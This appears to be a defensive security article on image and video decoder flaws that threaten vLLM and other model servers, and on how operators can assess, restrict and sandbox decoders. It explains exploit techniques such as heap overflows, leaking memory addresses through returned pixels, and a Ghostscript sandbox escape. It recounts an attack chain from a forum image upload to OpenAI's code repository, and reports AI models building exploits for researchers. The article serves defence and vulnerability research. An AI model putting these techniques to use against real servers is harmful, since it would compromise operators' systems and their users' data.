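According to OX Security, an attacker could run any command, steal data and move to other machines. What they could reach depends on how the operator set up the server, but the process that answers requests needs a good deal of access.

A vLLM server handles other users' prompts, pictures and answers in readable form, because it has to pass them to the model and return the results. Encrypting the connection between users and the server doesn't protect this data from an attacker inside the server. The attacker could record the conversations or change the answers before the server sends them.

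The server must also be able to read the model's weights, so an attacker who takes it over could copy them. This hardly matters for a public model, but a company may have spent a lot of money on a private one. Copying 140 gigabytes of weights over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes. An attacker could also plant a trojan by altering the weights in memory, as Costales and colleagues did in their experiments.

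Many servers also hold passwords or access tokens, for example to download private models or save files to cloud storage, often in environment variables or configuration files that the server can read. The attacker may be able to use these secrets to get into other systems and to return after the operator has repaired vLLM. An operator who finds signs of an attack should therefore replace them as well as rebuild the server.

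A container can keep the attacker away from other files on the host, but the prompts, weights and tokens are normally inside the container. Running the model and the decoder in separate processes doesn't protect the model either if both processes use the same account.

Red Hat rated the flaw Critical partly because the attack requires no login or user action. The company found no workaround that met its standards and released updated versions of its AI Inference Server and OpenShift AI products. OX Security advised operators who couldn't update to turn off the video model.

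### Media flaws in other model servers

The published media flaws in other model servers are less severe. Those in SGLang and mistral.rs let an attacker use up a server's memory but not write outside a buffer. The closest parallel to the vLLM attack is the one on WordPress through libheif, which combined the same two kinds of flaw. WordPress isn't a model server, but the technique doesn't depend on what the server does with the picture.

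vLLM itself has had other problems with files from web addresses. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes one in the code for a model called MiMo-V2-Omni. vLLM has a shared component that checks which addresses and local files a request may use, but this model's code fetched pictures and sound without it. A client could make the server contact internal machines or open files on its own disk. As with the error messages, developers had repaired the shared code, and code for one model went around it.

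The FFmpeg overflow could also affect servers that don't use vLLM or OpenCV. TorchCodec, for example, uses the machine's own FFmpeg and accepts versions as old as 4. On Ubuntu 22.04, whose FFmpeg package has no fix for CVE-2025-9951, a server that passes strangers' videos to TorchCodec could run the same faulty decoder. A crafted video might crash the server, but to run commands on it, an attacker would still need the right data next to the buffer and a way to find the C library in memory.

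## What decides whether a listed flaw can be exploited

An entry in a vulnerability database describes a mistake in certain versions of a library. Whether someone can use it against a particular server depends on things the database doesn't record, such as which packages the operator installed and what the application does with an upload. An operator can work this out by asking five questions in order:

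1. Is the vulnerable build installed?
2. Can a file in the affected format reach it?
3. Does the application call the affected function?
4. Does the attacker get any output back?
5. Do the system's defences hold?

An attacker cannot reach the flaw if the vulnerable build is not installed, the software never receives files in the affected format, or the vulnerable function never runs. If any of these is true, the operator can stop assessing the flaw. Output and defences affect how hard the attack is and how much damage it does.

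### Ruling a flaw out

Scanners are often wrong about whether a vulnerable library is installed. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-25990 python-pypillowfight* (2026) reports the overflow in Pillow's PSD reader against a Fedora package that only has a similar name, and Fedora took 84 days to close the report as "not a bug". An old version of a library can also be safe. SUSE (2026) lists the Pillow packages in openSUSE Leap 15.3 to 15.6 as not affected by a PSD flaw, probably because they predate Pillow 10.3.0, which introduced the faulty code.

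Settings can prevent files in a vulnerable format from reaching the decoder. The critical AVIF flaw in Next.js affected only websites that had turned on AVIF optimisation, according to The Hacker News' *Next.js Patches Critical AVIF and Windows Flaws Enabling Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). The application's own code matters just as much. Pillow's 2025 overflow in DDS textures affects only programs that save images in that format, as OSV's *GHSA-xg8h-j46f-w952* (2025) explains, so it does not affect an image classifier that only reads photographs and returns a label.

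Operators can easily rule out a flaw too soon, because a library may have callers they don't know about. PentesterLab (2026) describes research on two memory errors in Oj, a Ruby library that reads JSON. The researchers traced calls to Oj back through GitLab, a website for managing source code, and found that GitLab used the library to display changes in Jupyter notebooks, which few administrators would have guessed. Because users control the contents of those notebooks, the researchers could use the errors to run code on a GitLab server.

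### Two Pillow flaws from October 2026

Pillow 13.0.0 fixed two flaws that could let an attacker run commands, and the answers to the five questions are quite different for each. One is a heap buffer overflow in the reader for FlashPix, an image format from the 1990s. The other is in how Pillow passes an EPS file's name to Ghostscript.

| Question | FlashPix overflow, CVE-2026-112398 | EPS filename flaw, CVE-2026-112900 |
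|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable build | Pillow without the 13.0.0 fix, plus the olefile package | Pillow 2.6.0 to 12.3.0, plus Ghostscript |
| Format | a crafted FlashPix file | an EPS file, which can be harmless |
| Function | `Image.open` is enough | the program must open a file whose name the attacker controls |
| Output | the attacker doesn't need the picture back | the attacker doesn't need the picture back |
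| Defences | memory protections may make the attack harder | memory protections don't help |

Pillow doesn't need olefile for ordinary pictures, so many servers don't have it. But olefile also reads older Microsoft Office files, so a package that extracts text from documents or emails may have installed it. An operator can check by running `pip show olefile` in every Python environment on the machine.

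If olefile is installed, the FlashPix flaw is easy to reach, because Pillow identifies a file by its contents, not its extension. GitLab's copy of the advisory describes an attack that needs only one call to `Image.open`. A server that opens uploads just to check their dimensions is therefore exposed too, even though Pillow normally doesn't decode the pixels until later. The researchers who reported the flaw ran a command this way, but the same file might only crash a server with a different Python build and memory layout.

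In the EPS flaw, Ghostscript can interpret a specially chosen filename as instructions and follow them to a second file that contains commands, according to The Hacker News. The attack requires no memory error, but the attacker must control the filename and get the second file onto the machine. An upload service that keeps its users' filenames might allow both. A service that gives each upload a random name prevents the attack. So does a model server that passes uploads to Pillow from memory, because it doesn't pass on a filename from the attacker.

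ASLR can't stop the EPS attack because the attacker doesn't need to know any memory addresses. The damage depends mainly on what the account running Ghostscript can do.

An operator who rules out the EPS flaw because filenames are random still has to consider flaws in Ghostscript. CVE-2026-125396 is a use after free in Ghostscript's font loader that an attacker can exploit through a document's contents, whatever its filename. The flaw lets the document disable the sandbox that normally stops it from running commands. *How We Hacked the Pipes* (Yibelo, 2026) reports that almost every tested application that accepted file uploads could be made to pass a file with a trusted extension to Ghostscript.

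Pillow and other libraries pass EPS content to Ghostscript, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* (2026). Ghostscript 10.08.0 fixed the sandbox-escape flaw on 8 September, but Debian 12 still had a vulnerable version in mid-November. Installing Pillow 13.0.0 doesn't update Ghostscript, so a server that renders EPS files needs both updates. The Hacker News names applications including webmail, a print queue and WordPress plugins, but no model server.

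### Do severity scores overstate library flaws?

Pillow's maintainers rated the EPS flaw moderate because an attacker must control the filename, but that requirement barely affected the CVE record's score of 9.2. The ratings differ partly because CVSS 4.0 deducts little for such requirements. A network attack that gives full control without an account scores 9.3. If the attack also depends on a special condition that the attacker can't create, the score drops only to 9.2, even if that condition rules out most servers.

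Several other scores support the complaint that the ratings are too high:

- The DDS overflow has a score of 7.1, although few programs save pictures in that format.
- The growing JPEG 2000 buffer in Pillow has an 8.7, although the advisory in OSV claims only denial of service.
- The endless loop in Pillow's EPS reader has a 7.5 in OSV's record but a 5.3 in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59203* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. One way to arrive at 5.3 is to treat the loss of service as partial. That may be fair if one worker of many hangs, but not if the server has only one.

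A flaw's severity score also depends on the version of CVSS. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25990* (2026) lists the first PSD overflow at 8.9 under version 4.0 and 7.5 under version 3. An operator who patches only flaws that score above 8 would patch this one under version 4.0 but not under version 3.

High scores can be justified because a library's developers can't know who uses it. Under CVSS guidance, people scoring a library should assume a reasonable worst case, and some server using a widely used image library probably matches that case. A score based on the average user would fail to warn the most exposed operators.

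Some severity scores have also turned out too low. The CVE record classifies the Ghostscript flaw as local, but researchers reached it over the network through uploads, emails and print jobs. Two libheif flaws from May 2026, an out-of-bounds read and a heap buffer overflow (CVE-2026-32741), each have a score of 7.1. Intruder's copy of the overflow's record shows that the scorers expected only limited harm to data, although that kind of overflow can sometimes let an attacker run commands.

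Both complaints are justified. A score helps an operator decide which advisories to read first, but it is a poor basis for ignoring a flaw, because whoever assigned it was guessing how the operator's server works.

### From a forum upload to OpenAI's source code

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron used an image to break into OpenAI's help forum, and from there they reached one of OpenAI's private code repositories. rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describe the route:

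1. They uploaded a crafted HEIC picture to the forum, which runs on software called Discourse. Discourse's usual image checker couldn't read HEIC, so Discourse passed the file to ImageMagick, which used libheif.
2. A heap buffer overflow in libheif let them run commands on the forum's server and gave them administrative access.
3. The forum offered single sign-on, which lets people log in to one service with an account from another. A flaw in OpenAI's sign-on system let someone who controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who logged in there.
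4. Some OpenAI employees were among those people. One had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to GitHub, and the researchers used it to propose a harmless change in OpenAI's internal repository.

All this took less than 72 hours. The researchers reported the forum break-in on the morning of 25 July and stopped testing that afternoon. OpenAI confirmed its repair about 14 hours after the first report. It later paid them $6,500, but said that its bounty programme had explicitly excluded testing against the forum and that the award covered only the flaw on OpenAI's side.

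Discourse had a fix ready within two days and began running its image processing in a sandbox. Its advisory told people who host their own forums to rebuild them, because an update through the web interface might leave the old libheif in the container image.

The decoder flaw alone didn't give access to the repository. Trent (2026) argues in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* that the sign-on flaw did, and that people rather than AI chose the target. That is a fair correction to the more dramatic headlines, but without the decoder flaw the researchers would have needed another way into the forum.

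The public record of the libheif flaw is confusing. *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (Cornelißen, 2026) links the attack to CVE-2026-32882, which libheif 1.22.0 had fixed. When the attack happened, 67 days after the CVE became public, Debian 12 and 13 still had versions 1.19.7 and 1.19.8. Yet Intruder's *CVE-2026-32882* (2026) describes only an out-of-bounds read that could crash a program or leak memory contents into the image.

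The researchers describe a flaw that also allowed writing, in code that libheif's developers had changed the year before without marking the change as a security fix. Either the CVE record understates the flaw or the attack used a different one. Discourse scored the problem 8.8, while the score in the CVE record is 7.1. An administrator who read only the CVE record would have had little reason to expect a takeover.

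The target of the crafted picture was a web forum, not a model or a model server. A model server that uses Pillow can't open HEIC files without an add-on such as pillow-heif, which uses libheif. But iPhones save photographs as HEIC by default, so a service that accepts phone pictures has a good reason to install one. The other conditions of the attack apply more directly to model servers, which can also run an old library from their container image, send an unusual format to a decoder their operator never considered, and hold credentials for other systems.

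### HEIF Heist

Hacktron then looked for the same weakness elsewhere. Its *HEIF Heist*, from September 2026, describes attacks through libheif and libde265, the library that libheif uses to decode HEIC pictures. The company lists Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and Next.js among the affected products. No single fix covers the whole family of flaws, which spans several versions, but Hacktron recommends libheif 1.23.2 or later and the latest libde265.

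The researchers had to tailor each attack to the server's version of libheif. They first uploaded test pictures to work out which family of versions the server had, then built an image to match. Some attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads.

That many uploads would be hard to hide on a small service. At one upload every ten seconds, 3,000 attempts take more than eight hours, and many would probably crash a worker process. Limiting uploads per account would slow the attack further. On a large service, a few thousand pictures could go unnoticed among normal traffic, although the crashes would still appear in its logs.

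### Using returned pixels to defeat ASLR

Hacktron didn't publish its exploits, so the security company FORTBRIDGE set out to build one for WordPress. Tiron's account of the work shows why it matters whether a server returns a picture.

The overflow is in libheif's code for uncompressed images. A file can specify 16 bits per sample for one colour plane and 8 for another. Libheif allocated one byte per sample for the 8-bit plane but spaced its writes two bytes apart. For a plane of 100,000 samples, ignoring padding, it allocated 100,000 bytes and wrote across almost 200,000. The bytes written past the end of the buffer came from the file and could replace an address inside libheif's decoder object. When the program shut the decoder down, it used that address to find the next function to run.

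Tiron first uploaded other crafted pictures to find the memory addresses of the server's libraries. These pictures made libheif copy parts of memory into the image. WordPress makes smaller JPEG copies of each upload, and Tiron reconstructed the addresses from the pixels of those copies. JPEG compression changes pixel values slightly, so this is good evidence that lossy compression alone doesn't reliably hide leaked memory.

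The leaked addresses stayed useful because the server ran PHP in eight worker processes under one parent, and the libraries' addresses changed only when a new parent started. A crash in one worker therefore didn't force the attacker to start again. A model server that creates its decoding workers by copying a parent process would have the same weakness, while one that starts each worker afresh gets new addresses every time.

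The exploit also supported only two exact combinations of WordPress, PHP, ImageMagick, libheif and the C library, one on Ubuntu 26.04 and one on Debian 13, and it stopped if the leaked addresses matched neither. It required an account with permission to upload files, and it kept seven of the eight workers busy so that the last one behaved predictably. Even then, it worked for 6 of 8 newly started parent processes on Ubuntu (75%) and 22 of 24 on Debian (92%).

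The method depends on getting pixels back, so it wouldn't work directly on a model that answers only in text. However, vLLM's error messages leaked memory addresses without returning any pixels.

### Unreachable flaws and cheaper exploits

Operators often put off library updates on the grounds that most listed flaws can't be exploited on their systems. The individual cases make this plausible. Suppose that each of the five conditions favours the attacker on half of all servers, independently of the others:

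0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125, or about 3%

If a scan lists a flaw on 10,000 servers, and exploiting it requires five conditions, each met by half of the servers that remain, an attacker could exploit about 310 of them. The halves are invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for model servers, which would vary widely between flaws. For example, attackers could reach the overflow in Pillow's bundled OpenJPEG with default settings, while the DDS overflow needs an unusual application.

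The effort needed to exploit a reachable memory error is becoming less of a deterrent. Building a working attack used to take an expert weeks, so few people were expected to bother. In April 2026, a Hacktron researcher had Claude Opus build an exploit for the old copy of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. It took a week, $2,283 in API costs and about 20 hours of the researcher's help. If the researcher's time cost $150 an hour, the total was about $5,300.

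By the summer, building exploits had become faster. Cornelißen reports that Claude Opus 5 built the exploit for OpenAI's forum in hours instead of days. Hacktron estimates that HEIF Heist takes one to three days with a frontier model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, from the first test upload to running commands on the server.

These figures come from Hacktron, a company that sells AI-based security work. Its researchers were experts who knew which targets to choose, so a beginner with the same model might take much longer or fail. The cases also involve different software, so they can't be used to measure the rate of progress. Still, the estimates describe real exploits, because Hacktron carried out the attack on OpenAI's forum, and OpenAI and Discourse both repaired flaws as a result.

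When exploits take less work to build, the need to match exact library versions protects servers less. If thousands of operators run the same published container image, their servers have the same libraries, and an attacker can use one exploit that took three days to build against all of them. Test uploads like Hacktron's can identify the matching servers. It can also be worthwhile to build a separate exploit for a single valuable target, which once made sense only for governments and a few criminal groups.

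Some reasons for leaving a flaw unpatched will therefore last longer than others. Pillow's FlashPix reader can't work on a server without the olefile package, however good the attacker's AI model is. A better model also doesn't help if the application refuses the format or never calls the vulnerable function. But if the only reason is that the overflow is awkward to control or that ASLR hides the addresses, the protection depends on the time and skill an attack requires, and AI is reducing both. An operator should fix those flaws as if someone will exploit them, and recheck the others whenever the software changes, since installing a document-reading package can also install olefile.

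## Restricting what decoders accept and what they can reach

An operator can make a decoder flaw harder to exploit before a patch is available. The server can refuse the format that the flaw depends on, and it can run the decoder in an environment where a successful attacker gains very little. Both measures also help against unpublished flaws.

### Accepting fewer formats

Pillow's *Security* page counts more than 40 parsers behind `Image.open`. An application can narrow the choice with the `formats` parameter:

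`Image.open(upload, formats=("JPEG", "PNG"))`

Pillow then tries only those two readers and raises an error if neither recognises the file. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-7584* (2026) recommends this restriction as a workaround for the overflow in Pillow's PSD reader.

Checking the file extension doesn't restrict which decoder Pillow uses. Yibelo gave Pillow an EPS file with a `.png` extension, and Pillow started Ghostscript when the program loaded the pixels. Checking the first bytes with a separate tool is better, but the tool may classify a file differently from Pillow. Pillow's `formats` argument avoids this mismatch because the same check accepts the file and selects the decoder.

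Even when the `formats` parameter of Pillow's `Image.open` allows only JPEG, Pillow's JPEG reader also opens multi-picture MPO files, so the application should check the image's `format` attribute afterwards and reject MPO. The parameter also has no effect when other packages, such as imageio and scikit-image, call Pillow themselves. OpenCV's `imread` has no such parameter, so a program that uses it must check the file's first bytes itself.

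Compiling a library without the unwanted decoders removes them for all code that calls it. For example, Pillow can be compiled without JPEG 2000 support, and FFmpeg with only a few chosen video decoders. The operator then has to maintain that build and rebuild it for every security release. Deleting format readers from Pillow's internal list while the program runs is not a good substitute, because Pillow's developers don't support it as a security measure.

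The table applies a JPEG-and-PNG rule to some of the flaws that affected image and model servers in 2026.

| Flaw | What the attacker sends | Does the rule stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow's PSD overflow, CVE-2026-25990 | PSD file | yes |
| Pillow's FITS expansion, CVE-2026-40192 | FITS file | yes |
| Pillow's FlashPix overflow, CVE-2026-112398 | FlashPix file | yes |
| Pillow's EPS filename flaw, CVE-2026-112900 | EPS file | yes |
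| OpenJPEG overflow in Pillow's wheels | JPEG 2000 file | yes |
| libheif's mask overflow, CVE-2026-32741 | HEIF file | yes |
| Pillow's TIFF leaks, CVE-2026-112897 and CVE-2026-112404 | TIFF file | yes |
| Pillow's lossless JPEG overflow, CVE-2026-112403 | JPEG file | no |
| Pillow's 126-byte decompression bomb | animated PNG | no |
| Pillow's palette leak, CVE-2026-112898 | PNG file and a palette | no |
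| Pillow's rank filter overflow, CVE-2026-59197 | a huge filter size | no |
| vLLM's video takeover, CVE-2026-22778 | JPEG 2000 frames in a MOV file | only if a similar rule covers video |

The rule works well against flaws in rare formats, but it would have stopped only three of the 13 flaws that Pillow fixed in version 12.3.0: the EPS loop, the growing JPEG 2000 buffer and the McIdas read. Most of the others needed something besides an uploaded picture, such as a font, a PDF or a crop box chosen by the attacker. An application has to check those inputs separately.

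The main drawback of restricting formats is that the server rejects some users' files, such as the HEIC photographs that iPhones take by default. The service's app can convert these to JPEG on the phone, where a decoder flaw would not expose the server. Hacktron advises operators to disable HEIF and AVIF if they don't need them, and otherwise to isolate the decoder.

### Limiting sources and sizes

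A server that downloads media from web addresses should restrict where it connects. Otherwise a client can make it request an address on the operator's private network. On many cloud machines, for example, 169.254.169.254 is the address of a metadata service that may return credentials.

vLLM's *Security* page lists these settings for media:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `--allowed-media-domains` | not set | restricts downloads to the listed domains |
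| `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS` | redirects allowed | 0 stops a listed site from forwarding the server elsewhere |
| `VLLM_MAX_MEDIA_DOWNLOAD_SIZE_MB` | 256 | stops a download that grows too large |
| `VLLM_MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS` | 178,956,970 | rejects larger images before allocating their pixels |
| `VLLM_MAX_AUDIO_CLIP_FILESIZE_MB` | 25 | limits the compressed audio file |
| `VLLM_MAX_AUDIO_DECODE_DURATION_S` | 600 | limits the length of the audio |
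| `VLLM_MAX_AUDIO_DECODE_BYTES` | 268,435,456 | limits the memory for decoded audio |

Audio has both a time limit and a memory limit because a false sample rate in the file can make a long recording look short. Setting a size limit to 0 disables it.

The page lists no limit on a video's length, frame count or decoding time. If a 256-megabyte video expanded 2,500-fold, as PyTorch's example clip does, it would decode to 640 gigabytes. vLLM saves memory by keeping only 32 frames by default, but the decoder may still have to process thousands of frames to produce those 32, because most frames in a compressed video are stored as changes from earlier ones.

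A list of allowed domains does more to protect the private network than to keep out crafted files. vLLM's example list includes `upload.wikimedia.org` and `github.com`, and the public can upload files to both. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* describes a flaw in the domain check that could let an attacker send requests to an internal management service, because the check and the download code could interpret the same URL differently. A firewall that blocks the server's connections to internal addresses would stop such requests even if the domain check failed.

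vLLM's page also explains why the video takeover worked on servers with an API key. The key protects only certain groups of addresses, including those that start with `/v1`, and `/invocations` isn't one of them. The page recommends putting vLLM behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests first and forwards only those for approved addresses.

### Decoding in a separate process

File limits can't protect against a flaw in a format that the server accepts, such as the lossless JPEG overflow. The operator can instead assume that an attacker will take over the decoder, and so run the decoder in a process with no network access, credentials or model weights. This process, called a worker here, receives the file's bytes and returns pixels. Pillow's developers rank this isolation first in their list of ten recommendations and the format list sixth.

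The worker needs its own user account and an empty set of environment variables. A new process normally inherits its parent's variables, including any access tokens. According to vLLM's page, a process may also be able to read another's variables through `/proc` if both use the same account. When vLLM uses Ray to spread a model over several machines, it copies nearly all of the main process's variables to the other machines, so tokens can end up where the operator didn't put them.

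The way the worker returns its results matters too. Python's `multiprocessing` module normally sends objects between processes as pickle data, and loading pickle data can run code. An attacker who controlled the worker could use this to take over the main process. It is safer for the worker to send two whole numbers, the width and height, followed by raw bytes. The main process checks that both numbers are within its limits and that:

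bytes received = width × height × 3

If the processes share memory, the main process should copy the pixels before using them. Otherwise a hostile worker could replace a picture after a safety filter has checked it and before the model reads it. The worker can report errors as numbers from a fixed list, so that an error report can't contain a memory address.

An attacker who takes over the worker can still return false pixels. They gain nothing by doing this to their own upload, since they could have sent the false picture themselves. But if the worker then handled someone else's photograph, the attacker could copy or change it, so each worker should process one upload and then exit. The server can start replacements in advance so users don't wait for Python to load. It should start each one as a new program instead of copying a parent process, because copies share the parent's memory layout.

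### What confines the worker

On Linux, a program must ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. These requests are called system calls. Seccomp is a kernel feature that limits a process to an approved list of these calls. A worker that has already loaded its libraries needs little more than the calls for reading, writing, allocating memory and exiting.

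The vLLM attack ended by calling a C library function that starts a command. With a suitable seccomp filter, the kernel would have refused to start the command. The overflow would still have happened, and the attacker might have run code inside the worker, but that code could not have opened a connection or started another program. Seccomp filters need upkeep, because an updated library may use a system call that the filter doesn't allow. They also can't inspect filenames, so a filter either allows opening files or forbids it.

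A container gives the worker its own view of the file system and network, and lets the operator cap its memory. Containers on one machine share a kernel, so an attacker who exploits a suitable flaw in it can escape. Google's gVisor reduces this risk by putting a second kernel, written mostly in the memory-safe language Go, between the program and the host's kernel. This slows each system call. A decoder that works on bytes already in memory makes few calls, so it should lose less speed than a database or a web server.

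Isolation can also work inside a single process. RLBox, a tool researchers developed with Mozilla, confines a C library to its own region of memory. Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) describes the version in Firefox 95. Developers compile the library to WebAssembly, a format whose programs can reach only the memory assigned to them, and then compile the result to ordinary machine code. RLBox also marks every value from the library as untrusted, and the application won't compile until a programmer adds a check for each one.

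Mozilla chose this because separate processes use more memory and often require developers to restructure the program. Firefox 95 isolated a font library, a spelling checker and the code for Ogg media files, but no picture decoder. An earlier research version did isolate JPEG and PNG decoders. In Firefox 57, its developers compared isolation within one process, using a predecessor of WebAssembly called Native Client, with isolation in a separate process with a seccomp filter.

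| Cost | Within one process | Separate process |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a sandbox | about 1 ms | about 2 ms |
| Memory per sandbox | 1.6 MB | 2.4 MB |
| Decoding most JPEGs | 23% to 32% slower | up to 41% slower |
| Loading a web page | 3% slower | 13% slower |

The slowdown was larger for small, heavily compressed JPEGs, at about 80% and 140%, but that added less than 1.5 milliseconds per image. WebAssembly was slower at the time and made the font library take 85% longer, although its compilers have had years to improve since then.

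The overhead is probably lower for a model server than in these figures. Firefox calls the JPEG decoder many times for each picture, and every call crosses the boundary. A model server can send a whole file and receive a whole array, so it crosses only twice. A call to a separate process took 7.4 microseconds with the slower of two methods, so two crossings take about 15 microseconds. Copying the pixels takes longer, but is still quick compared with running a large model.

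### The Ghostscript sandbox that a document could switch off

A sandbox is much weaker if the program inside it also enforces it. Ghostscript's `-dSAFER` mode is supposed to stop a document from running commands or reaching other files, but Ghostscript does the checking itself and keeps the relevant settings in the same memory it uses to process the document.

CVE-2026-125396, the font loader flaw published in November 2026, let a crafted document change those settings. The document triggers a use-after-free that lets the attacker choose a value and the address where Ghostscript writes it. Yibelo used this to alter the data behind `-dSAFER`. The checks then passed, and Ghostscript ran the document's command.

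The kernel, by contrast, stores a seccomp filter outside the memory that the process can write to, and the process can't remove the filter. An attacker would also need a kernel flaw to get past the filter. RLBox works within one process, but its checks are also stored outside the memory that the library can write to.

In the published tests, the operating system's account permissions still limited the damage. *Upload2Shell* (2026), the index of affected applications, records commands running as `lp`, an account for printing, and `www-data`, an account for web servers. The attack worked in all five trials on the Roundcube webmail program and on each of four other web applications.

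Codean Labs' *CVE-2024-29510* (2024) explains how another memory flaw had already bypassed `-dSAFER` in Ghostscript versions 9.50 to 10.03.0. *Critical Ghostscript flaw exploited in the wild. Patch it now!* (Paganini, 2024) reports that attackers used that flaw. The Hacker News reports that the developer who fixed the 2026 flaw called the faulty step "an ancient piece of code well known to be a vulnerability".

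Yibelo's tests used Pillow 13.0.0, so the newest Pillow still passes EPS files to Ghostscript. Calling `load`, `crop` or `thumbnail` was enough to start Ghostscript, while OpenCV never started it. Yibelo also found image-decoding calls in the source code of three popular image generation programs, InvokeAI, AUTOMATIC1111 and ComfyUI, but doesn't report attacking them. An attack's success would depend on whether Ghostscript is installed and how the program opens the image.

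Most model servers don't need to read EPS files, so the operator can leave Ghostscript out of the container image. A seccomp filter that forbids starting programs also prevents Pillow from launching Ghostscript. If another library has Ghostscript built in, no separate program starts, so the filter has to restrict what the interpreter can do.

### Memory-safe decoders

Writing a decoder in a memory-safe language prevents most of the overflows that isolation is meant to contain. Rust checks that an access falls inside the buffer and stops the program if it doesn't. Wuffs, a language for handling file formats, requires the programmer to prove each access safe before the code will compile. The Wuffs compiler produces C code that other programs can include.

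These decoders can also catch some mistakes in wrappers, because a Rust function normally receives a buffer's address and length together. In the lossless JPEG flaw, Pillow gave libjpeg-turbo only the address, so the decoder couldn't detect that the buffer was too small for the row. In a Rust decoder, the oversized row would have caused an error, provided that the wrapper gave the correct length.

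Browsers and desktops have already switched for some formats:

- **PNG in Chromium.** In September 2025 Chromium's developers removed the setting that could turn the Rust decoder off. They later removed the C library libpng from the graphics library Skia as Chromium uses it, but postponed the final clean-up because it might break other projects, such as PDFium.
- **Most pictures in GNOME.** This Linux desktop adopted a new image library called glycin for its image viewer in 2023. In September 2025 it moved its older library, which most GNOME applications use, onto glycin as well, according to *Rust PNG crate gets even faster, used by GNOME and Chromium*. Glycin uses Rust decoders for most formats.
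- **JPEG XL in Chromium.** The standard decoder for this newer format is in C++. Google's Chromium team asked for a memory-safe one instead, as DevClass' *Google’s Chromium team decides it will add JPEG XL support* reports, and Januschka (2025), in *JPEG XL Decoding Support using jxl-rs*, proposed a decoder written entirely in Rust.

Rust decoders also exist for JPEG, GIF, WebP, BMP and TIFF, and Wuffs covers several of the same formats. Speed is no longer a strong reason to stay with C, at least for PNG, since Wuffs's developers measured their PNG decoder as faster than libpng. GNOME's developers already found libpng fast enough, and gave memory safety as one of their main reasons for switching.

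A Python server can't switch to a Rust decoder as easily as a browser can. Pillow and OpenCV still use the C libraries, so the operator has to install another package and change every call that opens an image. The new decoder may produce slightly different pixels, so it's worth measuring the model's accuracy again. Rust code can also contain sections marked `unsafe`, where the compiler doesn't enforce all of its rules.

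Video is the largest gap in memory-safe decoding. There is a Rust version of an AV1 decoder, rav1d, but most phone videos use H.264 or H.265, which servers usually decode with FFmpeg's C code. Memory safety also doesn't protect against a picture with enormous dimensions, so a server with Rust decoders needs the same limits on pixels, frames and time.

### Re-encoding uploads first

Many services convert every upload to a fresh JPEG or PNG before using it. This removes any odd structure in the original file, so later programs receive only ordinary pictures. But the converter has to decode the original first, so an attacker can target the converter instead.

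Tiron's attack on WordPress and Hacktron's on OpenAI's forum both did this. If a converter runs on the same machine and under the same account as the model, a flaw in it gives an attacker nearly as much access as a flaw in the model server would.

Sandboxing the converter helps, but its output may still be dangerous. An attacker who takes over the converter can make it produce a file crafted to exploit the model server's decoder. Having the converter output a raw pixel array is safer because the receiving program has almost nothing to parse. If the model server accepts only image files, a trusted process can check the array and encode it as a new image.

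Some of the sender's data can also remain after conversion. Pillow may keep comments and PNG text when it saves a picture, and its developers recommend copying the image and clearing its `info` record before saving. This matters for security as well as privacy, because the overflow in Pillow's JPEG encoder required both a colour profile and a comment.

Services sometimes re-encode only some of the media they receive. Around 2020, researchers found that Google re-encoded pictures on Google Sites but passed video and audio through unchanged. A crafted video on such a page triggered an old flaw in browsers where the researchers had removed the fix.

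Re-encoding is useful for stored files and training data because it can settle in advance how to handle transparency and rotation. People who check the new file then see the same picture that the model receives. Re-encoding takes extra processing time, and converting to JPEG loses some detail.

### A worked design

Suppose a company runs a vision model in vLLM for customers who send phone photos and videos of up to a minute. The service accepts direct uploads but not web addresses. A small gateway program receives each upload and passes the bytes to a new worker, which decodes and shrinks the picture, then returns raw pixels.

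The gateway checks the array and makes a new PNG from it for vLLM. For video, it makes a series of JPEGs, which vLLM accepts in place of a video file. vLLM therefore never opens a file that a customer made. A firewall blocks vLLM's outgoing connections, and a reverse proxy exposes only the gateway.

The numbers below are starting points, and an operator should adjust them after measuring real uploads.

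| Limit | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image formats | JPEG and PNG, one frame | covers ordinary photographs and screenshots |
| Image file | 20 MB | leaves room for a large phone photograph |
| Image size | 50 million pixels | admits a 48-megapixel photograph of 8,064 × 6,048 |
| Shortest side | 32 pixels | keeps out pictures like the one-pixel image that crashed vLLM |
| Image returned | 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, 12.6 MB | keeps small text readable |
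| Video formats | H.264 and H.265 in MP4 or MOV | covers most phones and excludes JPEG 2000 |
| Video file | 150 MB | one minute at 17 megabits per second takes 128 MB |
| Video size | 1,920 × 1,080 pixels | is more detail than the returned frames can hold |
| Frames decoded | 3,600 | equals one minute at 60 frames per second |
| Frames returned | 32, each 768 × 432 pixels, 32 MB in total | matches vLLM's default number |
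| Time | 5 seconds for an image, 30 for a video | ends endless loops |
| Memory per worker | 768 MB | fits the largest permitted photograph |
| Workers | 8 at once, 2 per customer | caps memory at 6.1 GB and stops one customer from using every worker |
| Crashes | 3 per customer per day | limits repeated attempts at an exploit |

The memory limit comes from a progressive JPEG, which stores a rough version of the picture first and adds detail later. The decoder has to keep frequency data for the whole picture, at two bytes per value:

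- The frequency data takes 50,000,000 × 3 × 2 = 300 MB.
- Pillow's pixels take 50,000,000 × 4 = 200 MB, because it uses four bytes even for three colours.
- The file, Python and the libraries take roughly 80 MB.

That makes 580 megabytes, which leaves 188 for temporary copies. For video, the worker shrinks each chosen frame before decoding the next, so it never holds all the frames at full size. If one processor core decodes 200 frames per second, 3,600 frames take 18 seconds, within the 30-second limit.

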